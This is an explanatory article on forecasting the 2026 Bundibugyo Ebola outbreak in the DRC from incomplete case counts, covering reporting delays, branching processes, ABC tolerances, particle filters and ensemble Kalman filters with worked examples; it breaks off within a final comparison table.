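# Forecasting an epidemic in progress from incomplete case counts

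## What is counted in an outbreak and what a forecast of it says

An epidemic forecast is an estimate of how many people an outbreak will infect in the coming weeks or months, or by the time it ends. Forecasters make it during the outbreak, using the cases that health authorities have found and published so far. A common method is to simulate many random outbreaks, keep the ones that agree with the published cases, and run those forward in time.

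Forecasters have used this method since May 2026 on an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The country had reported 12,550 confirmed cases by 2 December, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). This is a reported count, meaning the number of cases published by a given date, and it differs from the number of people who have caught the virus, which is unknown.

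### From infection to publication

*Case of Bundibugyo Virus Disease in Goma, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (Maisha, Serge and colleagues, 2026) describes a 35-year-old businesswoman who probably caught the virus around 1 May 2026, when she washed and dressed her sister-in-law's body in the city of Bunia. Her fever began on 9 May, after an incubation period (the time from infection to first symptoms) of about eight days; for this virus it can last from 2 to 21. A physician relative treated her for malaria. On 13 May a stool test showed amoebae, and she began a second drug. She did not go to a hospital until 15 May, after news of the outbreak in Bunia had come out. The hospital, in Goma, sent her blood to a laboratory, and the test was positive the next day. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026), which reconstructs the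 outbreak's first weeks from public documents, shows that Goma was among the places with confirmed cases by 17 May.

About 16 days passed between her infection and her appearance in the count, and for half of that time she had no noticeable symptoms. Modellers treat this delay as the sum of two random times, the incubation period and the wait from onset to report, which varies by place. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) gives a median wait of three days for Qatar and between five and six for Tokyo.

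The sister-in-law, by contrast, could be recorded at most as a probable case. She died on 1 May, when the hospital had no test for the virus, and no specimen was available. The DRC leaves probable cases out of its official count, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) noted in its *Partner Situational Awareness Report* (2026).

Other patients drop out, or wait, at other points along the way. Akem and Oben's figures for 27 May give an idea of how many:

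- Of 118 alerts about possible cases, teams had investigated 98 and judged 51 to be consistent with Ebola. They had taken samples from 35 of those 51 people. The remaining 16 could not yet become confirmed cases, whatever they were ill with.
- Laboratories had received or were awaiting 774 samples in all, and 126 of them still had no result. The laboratory in Ituri, the worst-hit province, analysed 3 of the 73 samples that reached it that day.
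- Six positive samples had arrived without their forms. They went into the national total, but nobody could assign them to a health zone, the local unit of the Congolese health system.

Tests can also miss cases. On 30 April a laboratory tested early patients for the better-known Zaire species of Ebola virus, and the results were negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa detected the real cause on 14 May, 20 days after the earliest known onset of symptoms.

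Reporting also changes during an outbreak. *Reservoir* (2026), a collection of simulated epidemics for training and testing models, includes epidemics in which the reported share of cases rises over time and reporting delays shorten. It also includes weekend dips and errors that affect whole laboratory batches. A rising share makes forecasting especially difficult. If 100 people fall ill every week, and surveillance teams find 30 cases one week and 60 in a later week, the reported number doubles even though the epidemic has not grown.

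### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

Health authorities keep a line list, a table with one row per patient, and sort the patients by how good the evidence is. The categories in WHO's *Ebola virus outbreak toolbox* (2024) are these:

| Category | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Anyone with sudden high fever and contact with an Ebola case or a sick or dead animal; anyone with sudden high fever and at least three of ten listed symptoms, such as headache, vomiting or hiccups; anyone with unexplained bleeding; any sudden, unexplained death |
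| Probable | A suspected case whom a clinician has evaluated, or a suspected case who died before anyone could take specimens and who had a link to a confirmed case |
| Confirmed | A suspected or probable case with a positive laboratory result |
| Non-case | A suspected or probable case with a negative laboratory result |

The suspected category is deliberately wide, and in a region with malaria it includes many people who have something else. Patients are reclassified as test results arrive, so the totals can change sharply even when the epidemic has not. For 27 May 2026, WHO (2026) listed 906 suspected and 125 confirmed cases in the DRC. Four days later, WHO AFRO's *Weekly External Situation Report 03, Data as of 31 May 2026* (2026) listed 116 suspected cases still under investigation and 321 confirmed cases. The ministry had reclassified people who tested positive as confirmed and removed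 those who tested negative. A forecaster who fitted a model to the suspected cases would have seen the epidemic collapse in those four days, while one who used the confirmed cases would have seen it grow to about two and a half times its size. By 6 June the confirmed count was 515, and WHO (2026) attributed part of the increase to laboratories working through stored samples.

### Cumulative and new counts

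A cumulative count covers everyone from the start of the outbreak to a given date. A new count covers one period only, and anyone can get it by subtraction. WHO (2026) gave a cumulative 11,613 confirmed cases in the DRC for 17 November, so the 12,550 of 2 December means 937 new ones in 15 days. In roughly the last two weeks of July the country had reported 1,481 new cases, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2026). The cumulative count was thus far higher in December than in July, while new cases were arriving more slowly. (Wider testing accounted for part of the July figure, so the comparison is rough.)

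A cumulative curve looks smooth and keeps rising even as an outbreak fades, and any error in it carries into every later total. Counts of new cases show changes sooner, but corrections distort them. For example, subtracting the DRC's total of suspected cases for 27 May from that for 31 May gives minus 790 new cases. Both kinds of count usually go by the date of the report, so a newly reported confirmed case may be someone who fell ill weeks earlier.

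### How one case leads to others

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects. R0 is its value before immunity or control measures reduce it. An outbreak tends to grow while R is above 1 and eventually dies out if R stays below 1.

R doesn't measure how quickly one infection follows another, so a forecaster also needs the serial interval, the time between the onset of illness in a case and in a person whom that case infected. In Ebola disease this interval is long, because patients do not infect others before they have symptoms and, as Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues (2026) note in *Notes from the Field*, are probably most infectious late in the illness and after death. A meta-analysis by Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *Ebola Virus Disease mathematical models and epidemiological parameters*, puts the mean between 13 and 17 days. With an R of 2, new cases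 double about every two weeks if the serial interval is 15 days, and about every five days if it is five days.

R is also an average. Some patients infect nobody and a few infect many, and the dispersion parameter, k, measures how uneven this is. A small k means a few cases cause most of the infections.

A branching process puts these pieces together. It is a simulation that starts with one case, draws at random how many people that case infects, does the same for each of them, and goes on until nobody infects anyone or the modeller stops it. Anyone can run a small one with a die. Let a roll of 1, 2, 3 or 4 mean that a patient infects nobody, a 5 that the patient infects three people, and a 6 that the patient infects six. The average is (3 + 6) ÷ 6, so R is 1.5. Here are two outbreaks under that rule:

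| Generation | Outbreak A: rolls | Outbreak A: new cases | Outbreak B: rolls | Outbreak B: new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 1 | 0 | 3, 6, 1 | 6 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 2, 5, 1, 4, 6, 3 | 9 |
| Total | | 4 | | 19 |

Outbreak A is over at four cases. Outbreak B has reached 19, and its nine newest patients have not yet had the chance to infect anyone. Even if health workers isolate all nine before they do, B will end at almost five times the size of A. The two outbreaks differ only by luck. Someone who knew who infected whom in both would wrongly estimate R as 0.75 for A (three infections from four patients) and 1.8 for B (18 infections from the first ten patients).

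Real models replace the die with a negative binomial distribution. One way to build it, which *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* sets out, is to give each patient a personal expected number of infections, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R, and then to draw the actual number from a Poisson distribution around that personal value. The probability that a patient infects exactly y people is then, in the notation of *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*:

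p(y) = [Γ(k + y) / (y! Γ(k))] × p₀^y × (1 − p₀)^k, where p₀ = R / (R + k)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The variance is R + R²/k, and the chance that a patient infects nobody is (1 + R/k)^(−k). The die above has the same mean and variance as this distribution with k = 0.6. Keeping R at 1.5 and changing only k gives the following:

| k | Variance | Patients who infect nobody | Outbreaks from one case that die out by chance |
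|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.75 | 65% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 5.25 | 47% | 74% |
| 1 | 3.75 | 40% | 67% |
| Very large (Poisson) | 1.5 | 22% | 42% |

When k is small, most introductions of a virus die out, and the few that persist do so because one or more patients infected many people. By the time anyone forecasts an outbreak, it is usually one of those few.

### Nowcasts, forecasts and projections

Suppose the serial interval in outbreak B is always 15 days and every case reaches the published count seven days after onset, the time it took to confirm the woman in Goma. On day 45 the nine patients of the third generation fall ill, which brings the true total to 19, while the published count is 10.

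A nowcast is an estimate of how many cases have already occurred, including those not yet reported. A good nowcast on day 45 would be near 19 cases. Although it describes the present, it can be as uncertain as a forecast when many cases are never reported.

A short-term forecast gives the number of cases at a date some days or weeks ahead, and the horizon is the time from the latest data to that date. For day 60 the horizon is 15 days, and the number of new cases depends on nine rolls of the die. The median is 12 new cases, which means the result is about as likely to be above 12 as below it. The balance is only approximate because the count moves in steps of three. A 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a probability of 95%, runs from 0 to 27. This range is wide even though it assumes that the forecaster knows the rule of the die and all 19 cases. Forecasters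 can check only afterwards, over many forecasts, whether their intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

It also matters whether a forecast predicts cases or reports. In this example, the count published on day 60 is certain to be 19, because that day's cases take another week to appear. A short-term forecast of reports is therefore partly a forecast of the reporting process.

A final-size projection gives the total number of cases when the outbreak ends. The die alone is not enough to make this projection. If R stayed at 1.5, outbreak B would have about a 12% chance of dying out by luck and would otherwise grow without limit. Any finite final size for a large outbreak therefore depends on an assumption about how control measures, changes in behaviour or immunity will bring R down, and the counts so far may hold little information about that.

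A scenario projection is an estimate of what would happen if a stated assumption held. For example, if health workers isolated six of the nine patients in time, the other three would infect 4.5 people on average. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) used a branching process to make such projections for the CDC, assuming that 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of patients with symptoms went into isolation from 24 May. They did not predict which of these percentages the response would achieve. When such a projection differs from the later count, the model may be wrong, or the assumption may not have come true.

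### Many epidemics behind the same counts

All of these estimates are difficult because many different epidemics could have produced the same few noisy counts, and those epidemics have different futures. A forecaster on day 45 sees ten published cases. They fit outbreak B, in which nine more people are already ill. They also fit an outbreak that is over because all six second-generation patients rolled a 4 or lower. And they fit one in which surveillance finds a third of the cases, so that about thirty people had fallen ill by a week ago and an unknown number have since. The real outbreak posed the same problem in June 2026. According to the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), several combinations of parameter values could plausibly explain the observations, and the projections varied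 widely as a result. Epistorm, a modelling group led from Northeastern University, faced this problem with even less data when it estimated the size of the epidemic from two infected travellers whom Uganda had detected in Kampala. The fewer such travellers the group assumed surveillance abroad would catch, the larger its estimate of the epidemic.

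## How simulated outbreaks are matched to reported counts

Forecasters have two main ways to find simulated outbreaks that agree with the reported counts. The simpler way, the one-step filter, is to simulate whole outbreaks and throw out those that disagree with the reports. A particle filter works through the reports in order and corrects a set of simulations at each one.

### The one-step filter

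Worden, Wannier and colleagues (2019), in *Projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact*, applied a one-step filter to the Ebola outbreak that began in the north-east of the DRC in 2018. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Draw parameters at random: a starting value of R from the range seen in earlier Ebola outbreaks, a rate τ at which R declines, and a k of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
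2. Simulate an outbreak from a single case as a branching process, with a serial interval of 14.5 days on average.
3. Compare the simulated cumulative count with the reported one on chosen dates. In the longer data sets these were five dates spread evenly over the outbreak, plus the latest.
4. Keep the run if it matches the first count exactly and stays within a tolerance of each later one. Otherwise discard it.
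5. Repeat until 320 to 330 runs have survived, and continue each survivor until it produces no more cases.

A simulated outbreak is accepted only if its case count differs from the reported count by no more than a set amount, called the tolerance. Worden and colleagues adjusted the tolerance mainly so that simulations were accepted at a steady rate.

The decline in R is called quenching. On day d of the outbreak, R equals its starting value times e^(−τd), so with a starting value of 2 and a τ of 0.01 per day, it reaches 1 after about 69 days. Each run has its own starting value and τ, so the forecaster only has to choose a plausible range of speeds for the slowdown in advance, rather than a single speed.

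### Why the survivors are a fair sample

Under the die rule that generated outbreaks A and B, a 5 infects three people, a 6 infects six, and R is 1.5. Suppose the forecaster is unsure whether that rule holds or a milder one, under which only a 6 infects anyone, and then only three people, so that R is 0.5. Ten cases have appeared by the end of the second generation. The forecaster simulates 100,000 outbreaks under each rule and keeps the runs that also have ten cases at that point, about 6,800 from the first rule and 1,200 from the milder one. R is 1.5 in half of all the runs, but in 85% of those kept.

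This is Bayes' theorem, carried out by counting. The even split at the start is the prior, meaning the probabilities before the data come in. The survival rates of 6.8% and 1.2% are the likelihoods, the chance of seeing these data under each rule. The split among the survivors is the posterior, the probabilities once the data are taken into account. In general, for parameters θ, a simulated history x and reported counts y:

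p(θ, x | y) ∝ p(θ) × p(x | θ) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right comes from drawing the parameters, and the second comes from simulating the outbreak. The third comes from keeping or discarding the run, and is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. With a tolerance above zero, the kept runs show what is probable given counts close to those reported, rather than exactly equal to them, which is why statisticians call the approach approximate Bayesian computation. Worden and colleagues interpreted their kept runs in the same way. They ran simulations with no vaccination, low coverage and high coverage, and took each scenario's share of the kept runs as a measure of how well it explained the outbreak.

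The formula contains x as well as θ, so the survivors are also a sample of what may have happened so far. Of the 6,800 survivors with an R of 1.5, about 68% had three new cases and then six, while the rest had six and then three. All of them have ten cases in total, but six patients are about to infect others in the first group and only three in the second, so the next generation will average 9 cases in the first group and 4.5 in the second. Matching on more than one date can separate outbreaks like these, which have the same total. If the forecaster also requires a total of four cases at the end of the first generation, as in outbreak B, the whole second group is rejected.

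A weak comparison with reported counts barely changes the prior. The prior in CDC's *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) corresponds to an R0 of about 2.5. Mooring and colleagues kept 500 runs that had reached 50 deaths by 24 May 2026 and whose first death came at least a month earlier. The median R0 among these runs was 2.51, close to the prior, because a fast outbreak that started late can reach the same total as a slower one that started early. The R0 in those projections therefore came almost entirely from earlier outbreaks rather than the 2026 data.

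### What it costs to discard

Suppose a run has a 0.2 chance of matching the reported count at each of five dates, independently. It matches all five with probability 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125, so getting 320 full matches takes about a million runs. With six dates, that rises to five million. With weekly reports over half a year, getting a single full match would take more than 10¹⁸ runs.

In practice, matches on successive dates are correlated, because a run that is close to the cumulative count on one date starts the next interval close to it. Even so, few runs match all the counts. Kelly, Worden and colleagues (2019), in *Projections of Ebola outbreak size and duration with and without vaccine use*, kept 21,036 of 122,683,392 runs, or one in 5,832, for an outbreak of about 50 cases in 2018. As data from the later outbreak grew, Worden and colleagues matched runs on six dates instead of every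 report to keep the computation manageable.

The simulations are easy to speed up somewhat, because the runs are independent and can be shared among many computers, and because a run can stop at its first miss. In the example with five dates, a run that stops this way covers an average of 1.25 of the five stretches between dates, so the million runs take 1.25 million stretches of simulation instead of five million. Neither step prevents the larger waste, which is that a run that matches four dates and misses the fifth contributes nothing, and its replacement has to start again from the first case.

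### The particle filter

A particle filter saves the partial successes. Gordon and colleagues published the basic version, the bootstrap filter, in 1993. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, set it out for epidemiologists. The forecaster starts with a large number of simulated outbreaks, called particles, and does three things for each new report:

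1. Propagate: simulate every particle forward to the date of the report.
2. Weight: give each particle a weight equal to the probability of the reported count if that particle were the true epidemic. The rule for this probability is the observation model.
3. Resample: draw a new set of the same size from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to the weights. Good particles tend to appear several times in the new set, and bad ones tend to disappear.

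In an example update with three particles, the expected case counts for one week are 8, 12 and 20, and health authorities report 11 cases. Under a Poisson observation model, the probability of 11 reports for a particle with an expected count of λ is e^(−λ) λ¹¹ / 11!.

| Cases the particle expects | Probability of 11 reports | Weight after rescaling to a sum of 1 | Average number of copies after resampling |
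|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.072 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 0.114 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The particles' average expected count was 13.3 cases before the report and is 11.0 after weighting. Resampling removes the particle with an expected count of 20 about 85% of the time. A keep-or-discard rule with a tolerance of three cases would always have removed that particle and given the other two equal weight, although the reported count is clearly more probable under one of them.

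The probabilities before rescaling have a second use. Their average, 0.066 here, estimates how probable this report was given the earlier ones. Multiplying such averages over all the reports gives an estimate of the likelihood of the whole series under the chosen parameters:

p(y₁, …, y_T | θ) ≈ ∏ₜ [(1/N) Σᵢ wₜⁱ]

N is the number of particles and wₜⁱ is the weight of particle i at report t, before rescaling. If the average weight at the next report were 0.08, the estimate for the two reports together would be 0.066 × 0.08, or about 0.005. A forecaster can use this estimate to compare sets of parameters.

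In the example with five dates, suppose the forecaster keeps the same rule for what counts as a match but uses 1,600 particles. About 320 match at the first date. The forecaster copies these until there are 1,600 again, simulates to the second date, and repeats the process for the remaining dates. This takes 8,000 stretches of simulation in total, compared with 1.25 million before.

The 320 particles left at the end carry less information than 320 independent ones would, because many are copies with a shared past. After many resamplings, almost all particles descend from a few early ones, a form of degeneracy that leaves the filter with little information about the first weeks of the outbreak. Steyn and colleagues reduce this problem by resampling only the recent part of each history and leaving the older part unchanged. The recent part must be longer than both the longest serial interval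 and the longest reporting delay, since earlier cases could otherwise still affect today's. Worden and colleagues put the longest serial interval for Ebola disease at 36 days, so the recent part must cover more than five weeks.

Degeneracy can also happen in a single update, when one particle gets nearly all the weight. Forecasters check for this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 2.1 for the three particles above, and would be 3 if their weights were equal and 1 if one particle had all the weight. Some forecasters resample only when the effective sample size gets too low, as in *Forecasting influenza outbreak dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data*. Temfack and Wyse (2025) describe half the number of particles as a common threshold in *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for Online Inference in Stochastic Epidemic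 Models*.

In the worst case every weight is zero, and nothing is left to resample. This can happen if the observation model treats each true case as either reported or missed, because a particle with nine true cases then gets zero weight when 11 are reported. *Predictive accuracy of particle filtering in dynamic models supporting outbreak projections* (Safarishahrbijari, Teyhouee and colleagues, 2017) uses a negative binomial observation model partly because it gives such a particle some weight.

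More particles make the calculation more stable. Steyn and colleagues found 100,000 enough for steady daily estimates in all their examples, and about 1,000 when they needed only the likelihood. But no number of particles can make up for a bad model. In their first model of New Zealand's first COVID-19 wave, the expected number of cases on day t was

E[Cₜ] = Rₜ Σᵤ Cₜ₋ᵤ ωᵤ

where ωᵤ is the probability of a serial interval of u days. This treats every case as someone infected in New Zealand, and it gave a peak R of 6.8, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian range for an unknown quantity) from 4.9 to 10.3. In a second model they separated out people infected abroad and allowed for noise in reporting. The peak R fell to 1.7, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.4. The two intervals don't even overlap, though both come from the same outbreak and the same kind of filter.

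### Daily forecasts in Singapore

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, a group in Singapore ran a particle filter every day and posted the results on a public website. *Real-Time Epidemic Monitoring and Forecasting of H1N1-2009 Using Influenza-Like Illness* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2010) describes how the group set it up in about a month with no budget. They e-mailed family doctors and clinics at 535 addresses, and 23 clinics agreed to take part. The doctors reported each day's patients with respiratory illness by 2 p.m. the next day, by fax or e-mail. An hour later, the site had a new forecast from 10,000 particles.

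Many patients with fever and a cough had something other than pandemic influenza, so the observation model included a constant background level of other illness. Doctor visits also varied by day, with few at the weekend and many on Monday. The group had not expected this, and it made the forecasts less accurate, especially from Sunday to Monday. In mid-July they gave weekends a separate rate, and later they gave each day of the week its own.

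By mid-July the forecasts correctly put the peak at the start of August but greatly overestimated its height. Ong and colleagues thought the correct timing might have been luck. By the end of July, forecasts for the following week were off by an average of about one patient per doctor per day, at a time when doctors were seeing about three. The system finally estimated that 13% of the population had caught the virus, with an interval from 9% to 19%. A separate study of antibodies in adults also gave 13%. The system was much better at estimating what had happened than at predicting the size of the peak two or three weeks ahead.

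### Parameters that are fixed but unknown

Each particle in the Singapore model also had its own values for the infection rate, the length of the infectious period and other constants. Resampling can copy or delete these values, but it never creates new ones. After enough reports, all 10,000 particles would have had the same few values, and the forecasts would have greatly understated the uncertainty. Ong and colleagues therefore pulled each particle's values slightly towards the average after every resampling and added a little random noise. This keeps the values varied, but the result only approximates the posterior.

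Another remedy is to let a parameter drift. Modellers often treat the transmission rate β, the rate at which infectious people infect others, as a random walk on a logarithmic scale:

log βₜ = log βₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ν. If ν is 0.1 per day, a typical drift over 30 days multiplies or divides the rate by about 1.7. This drift suits transmission, which changes as people become more careful or the authorities intervene. It suits a biological constant such as the incubation period less well, because the noise keeps adding uncertainty to the estimate of a fixed value, when more data should make that estimate more precise.

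Safarishahrbijari and colleagues let both the rate of contact between people and the share of cases reported to the authorities vary over time. Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, point out that the counts alone may not be enough to separate the two. They instead take the reported share from expert knowledge, so the accuracy of their other estimates depends on the accuracy of that figure.

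Iterated filtering, which Ionides and colleagues introduced in 2006, lets the parameters drift only temporarily. The modeller runs a particle filter through the whole series while adding noise to the parameters, so that resampling favours the better values. Each later pass starts from the result of the last one and uses less noise. As the noise shrinks to nothing, the parameters settle on the values that make the data most probable. The search can be laborious. *Age-specific differences in the dynamics of protective immunity to influenza* started from 100 random combinations of parameters and ran the filter in rounds of 50 passes. The method requires only the ability to simulate the epidemic, so *Informing policy via dynamic models* (2024) could use it on a complicated model of cholera in Haiti. But it produces a single best estimate. To get a range, the modeller has to fix a parameter at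 one value after another and see how quickly the likelihood falls, as in *Model selection and parameter estimation for dynamic epidemic models via iterated filtering*, a study of rotavirus in Germany.

Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo, or particle MCMC, gives a full posterior. The modeller starts with one set of parameters, proposes a slightly different set, and runs an entire particle filter to estimate the proposal's likelihood. The modeller moves to the proposal if it is more probable than the current set, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the proposal's posterior probability divided by the current set's. With equal priors, a proposal whose log-likelihood is lower by 1 has a 37% chance of being accepted. Over many steps, the time spent at each value is proportional to its posterior probability. Steyn and colleagues' simple model of New Zealand took about 10 seconds to run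 on a laptop, and their second model took about 50 seconds. Larger models take far longer, and the whole calculation has to be repeated after each new report.

SMC² (sequential Monte Carlo squared) avoids most of that restarting. It is a particle filter whose particles are sets of parameters, each with its own inner particle filter. Each new report changes the weight of a parameter set according to how well its inner filter predicted the report. When the effective sample size falls below half the number of parameter sets, the modeller resamples the sets and moves each one with a few steps of particle MCMC. These steps supply new parameter values, since resampling only copies existing ones.

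Those steps have to go back to the first day of data, so they get slower as the epidemic goes on. In their work on online inference, Temfack and Wyse looked back only over a fixed window. For Ireland's first year of COVID-19, they used an 80-day window and 1,000 parameter sets with 500 particles each, or half a million simulated epidemics at a time. The full year took less than five hours on a desktop computer. This approach assumes that the parameters are constant and that all the parameter sets fit the data from before the window equally well. A short window also makes the estimates slightly less certain. The method helps little in the first weeks of an outbreak, when, as Temfack and Wyse acknowledge, there is too little data to estimate the parameters well.

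### Ensemble Kalman filters

An ensemble Kalman filter also starts with a set of simulations, here called members, but it neither discards nor copies any. It moves all of them towards the report. The size of the move comes from assuming that the members' predictions and the errors in the reports both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each member's expected count changes by

K × (reported count − expected count), where K = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

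V₁ is the variance of the members' predictions and V₂ is the variance of the reporting error. K is close to 1 when the members' predictions differ widely, which gives the report a lot of weight, and close to 0 when the reports are noisy.

In the same example, the three simulations predict 8, 12 and 20 cases, and the report is 11. The predictions have a variance of 37.3. For Poisson reports the error variance equals the mean prediction, 13.3, so K is 0.74. The update moves the three predictions to 10.2, 11.3 and 13.4, which average 11.6, compared with 11.0 in the particle filter. (The usual version also adds a random error to the report for each member, which this example omits.) The member that predicted 20 cases stays in the ensemble, whereas the particle filter would probably have lost it. The update also changes unobserved quantities. If the members with a higher R also predicted more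 cases, a low report lowers R throughout the ensemble.

Because no member dies out, a fairly small ensemble is often enough. Temfack and Wyse replaced the inner particle filters of SMC² with ensemble Kalman filters and timed both versions on three simulated epidemics. Computing time fell from 38–65 minutes to 8–11 minutes, and most estimates were about equally close to the truth. The main exception was ν, which sets how fast the transmission rate drifts. Unlike ordinary SMC², which gets ever closer to the true posterior as particles are added, the ensemble version retains the error from assuming a bell curve however many members it has.

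That assumption is reasonable for thousands of influenza cases a week, and influenza forecasters have used both kinds of filter for years. Yang, Karspeck and Shaman (2014), for example, tried three of each in *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting of Influenza*. The assumption is much less reasonable for a new Ebola outbreak. Because a few patients cause most of the infections, the possible counts for next month cluster near zero, with a long tail of higher counts. Temfack and Wyse warn that their version can overstate the uncertainty when counts are very low, and they recommend other methods in that case. The one-step filter and the particle filter need no assumption about the shape of that distribution, and simulating a few dozen cases millions of times takes little computing time.

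## How much mismatch with the counts to allow

The one-step filter works without a bell curve but requires a tolerance setting, which is also an assumption about how wrong the reported counts can be.

### Keeping runs within a tolerance

In approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), the general method behind the one-step filter, the modeller reduces both the simulated and the real data to a few numbers, called summary statistics, and measures the distance between the two sets. The one-step filter uses the cumulative counts on the chosen dates as its summary statistics, and the distance is the largest gap between simulated and real counts on any of those dates. If the tolerance is unlimited, the filter keeps every run, and the forecaster is left with the prior.

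Suppose the reported cumulative counts on three dates are 10, 18 and 30, and the forecaster has six simulated outbreaks:

| Run | Cumulative counts | Largest gap | Total at a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 17, 31 | 1 | 45 |
| B | 12, 20, 27 | 3 | 33 |
| C | 9, 23, 35 | 5 | 49 |
| D | 10, 14, 24 | 6 | 31 |
| E | 13, 25, 44 | 14 | 80 |
| F | 8, 16, 33 | 3 | 58 |

A tolerance of ±3 keeps A, B and F, whose later totals have a median of 45 and range from 33 to 58. A tolerance of ±6 adds C and D, which leaves the median at 45 and widens the range slightly, to 31–58. Keeping all six raises the median only to 47 but the top of the range to 80. The tolerance mainly affects the range, so a forecaster who looked only at the median would miss most of its effect.

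### The error model behind a tolerance

Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, showed what a tolerance assumes. He started from a simple equation:

reported data = output of the model at its best parameter values + error

Suppose the modeller keeps each run with a probability proportional to that of the error that would explain the gap between its output and the reported counts. Wilkinson proved that the kept runs are then an exact sample from the posterior for the model with that error included. Keeping every run within a tolerance and discarding the rest is the special case in which all errors within the tolerance are equally probable and larger ones are impossible. Wilkinson describes approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) as giving "exact inference, but for the wrong model".

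The proof is short for a tolerance of ±3 on a single count. If the error is equally likely to be any whole number from −3 to 3, each value has a probability of 1/7. The likelihood of a set of parameters is then 1/7 times the chance that a run with those parameters produces a count within three cases of the reported one. That chance is also the share of those runs that the filter keeps. The factor of 1/7 is the same for all parameters, so it cancels when the forecaster compares their likelihoods.

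Using a ±3 band therefore means assuming that a report is as likely to be wrong by three cases as to be exactly right, that it is never wrong by four, and that errors on different dates are independent. Few people who have worked with outbreak data would believe these assumptions, and Wilkinson considers uniform error a poor choice in most situations.

A graded rule can be more realistic than a keep-or-discard rule, but the same cut-off means something different in each. Wilkinson discusses an example from genetics, where an earlier team compared the two rules at the same cut-off and found the graded one more accurate. He points out that the graded rule assumed an error variance only 60% as large as the other's, so the comparison favoured it.

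### New cases between two dates

A band of ±3 on cumulative counts allows the number of new cases between two reports to be wrong by up to six, because the error in new cases is the difference between the errors in the two counts. In the example, the reported count rises from 18 to 30, which means 12 new cases. A run that rises from 21 to 27 has only six new cases, and one that rises from 15 to 33 has 18, but both stay within the band.

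A tolerance of ±3 keeps both run B and run F, but B has seven new cases in the last interval and F has 17. These patients are about to infect others, and B later reaches 33 cases while F reaches 58.

Independent errors on cumulative counts also imply that a mistake in one total does not carry over to the next. If the second total is three too high and the third is right, the reports overstate new cases by three in one interval and understate them by three in the next. This could happen when somebody soon removes duplicate records, but a patient whom nobody ever finds is missing from every later total.

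### Allowing more error in one direction

A symmetric band assumes that the reports are right on average. If health workers find only two thirds of cases, the run that matches the reports of 10, 18 and 30 has true totals of 15, 27 and 45. A tolerance of ±3 rejects this run on the first date, and keeping it on all three dates requires a tolerance of at least ±15.

An asymmetric band is a rough way to allow for missed cases. If a simulated total may be up to six above the report or three below it, the filter keeps A, B, C and F, and the median later total is 47. If the limits are reversed, it keeps A, B, D and F, and the median is 39. The two bands are equally wide, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about which way the reports err.

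Worden and colleagues used such a band for most of their later data sets. Their simulated totals could be at most 15 below the reported count, but in the last data set they could be up to 150 above it. They reasoned that a published total falls only when the authorities remove wrongly classified cases, which they expected to be rare. In Wilkinson's terms, using this band assumes that a true total 150 above the report is as plausible as one equal to it, and that the report misses about 68 cases on average. The accepted simulations can contain more cases than the authorities have published. If the forecaster uses them to predict published counts without allowing for the missing cases, the forecast can be too high.

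### Poisson and negative binomial reports

Instead of choosing a band, a forecaster can write down an observation model. The binomial version, in which each true case is either reported or missed, rules out extra reports, although misdiagnoses and clerical errors do produce them, as *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* points out. The Poisson model allows extra reports, but it fixes the variance at the mean, μ. The negative binomial model has another parameter, the size s:

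variance = μ + μ²/s

A small size s means noisy reports, and a very large one gives the Poisson model again. The meaning of φ varies between papers. A large φ means noisy reports in Temfack and Wyse, who use it for 1/s, but nearly Poisson reports in *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission*, which uses it for s.

In the earlier particle filter example, three particles expected 8, 12 and 20 cases and the report was 11. With a size of 5, their weights change as follows:

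| Cases the particle expects | Weight, Poisson | Weight, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The particle with an expected count of 20 cases now has a 44% chance of being removed in resampling, instead of 85%. If the report of 11 was low because a laboratory had fallen behind, it is useful to still have that particle when the missing results arrive. But if the report was accurate, the forecast is less certain than it needs to be.

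The same models can replace the tolerance in a one-step filter. The forecaster keeps every run and weights it by the probability of the reported new cases, which are 10, 8 and 12 in the six-run example. These are the resulting shares of the total weight, with the ±3 band for comparison:

| Run | New cases | ±3 band on totals | Poisson | Negative binomial, size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 7, 14 | 33% | 45% | 25% |
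| B | 12, 8, 7 | 33% | 11% | 14% |
| C | 9, 14, 12 | 0 | 11% | 16% |
| D | 10, 4, 10 | 0 | 10% | 12% |
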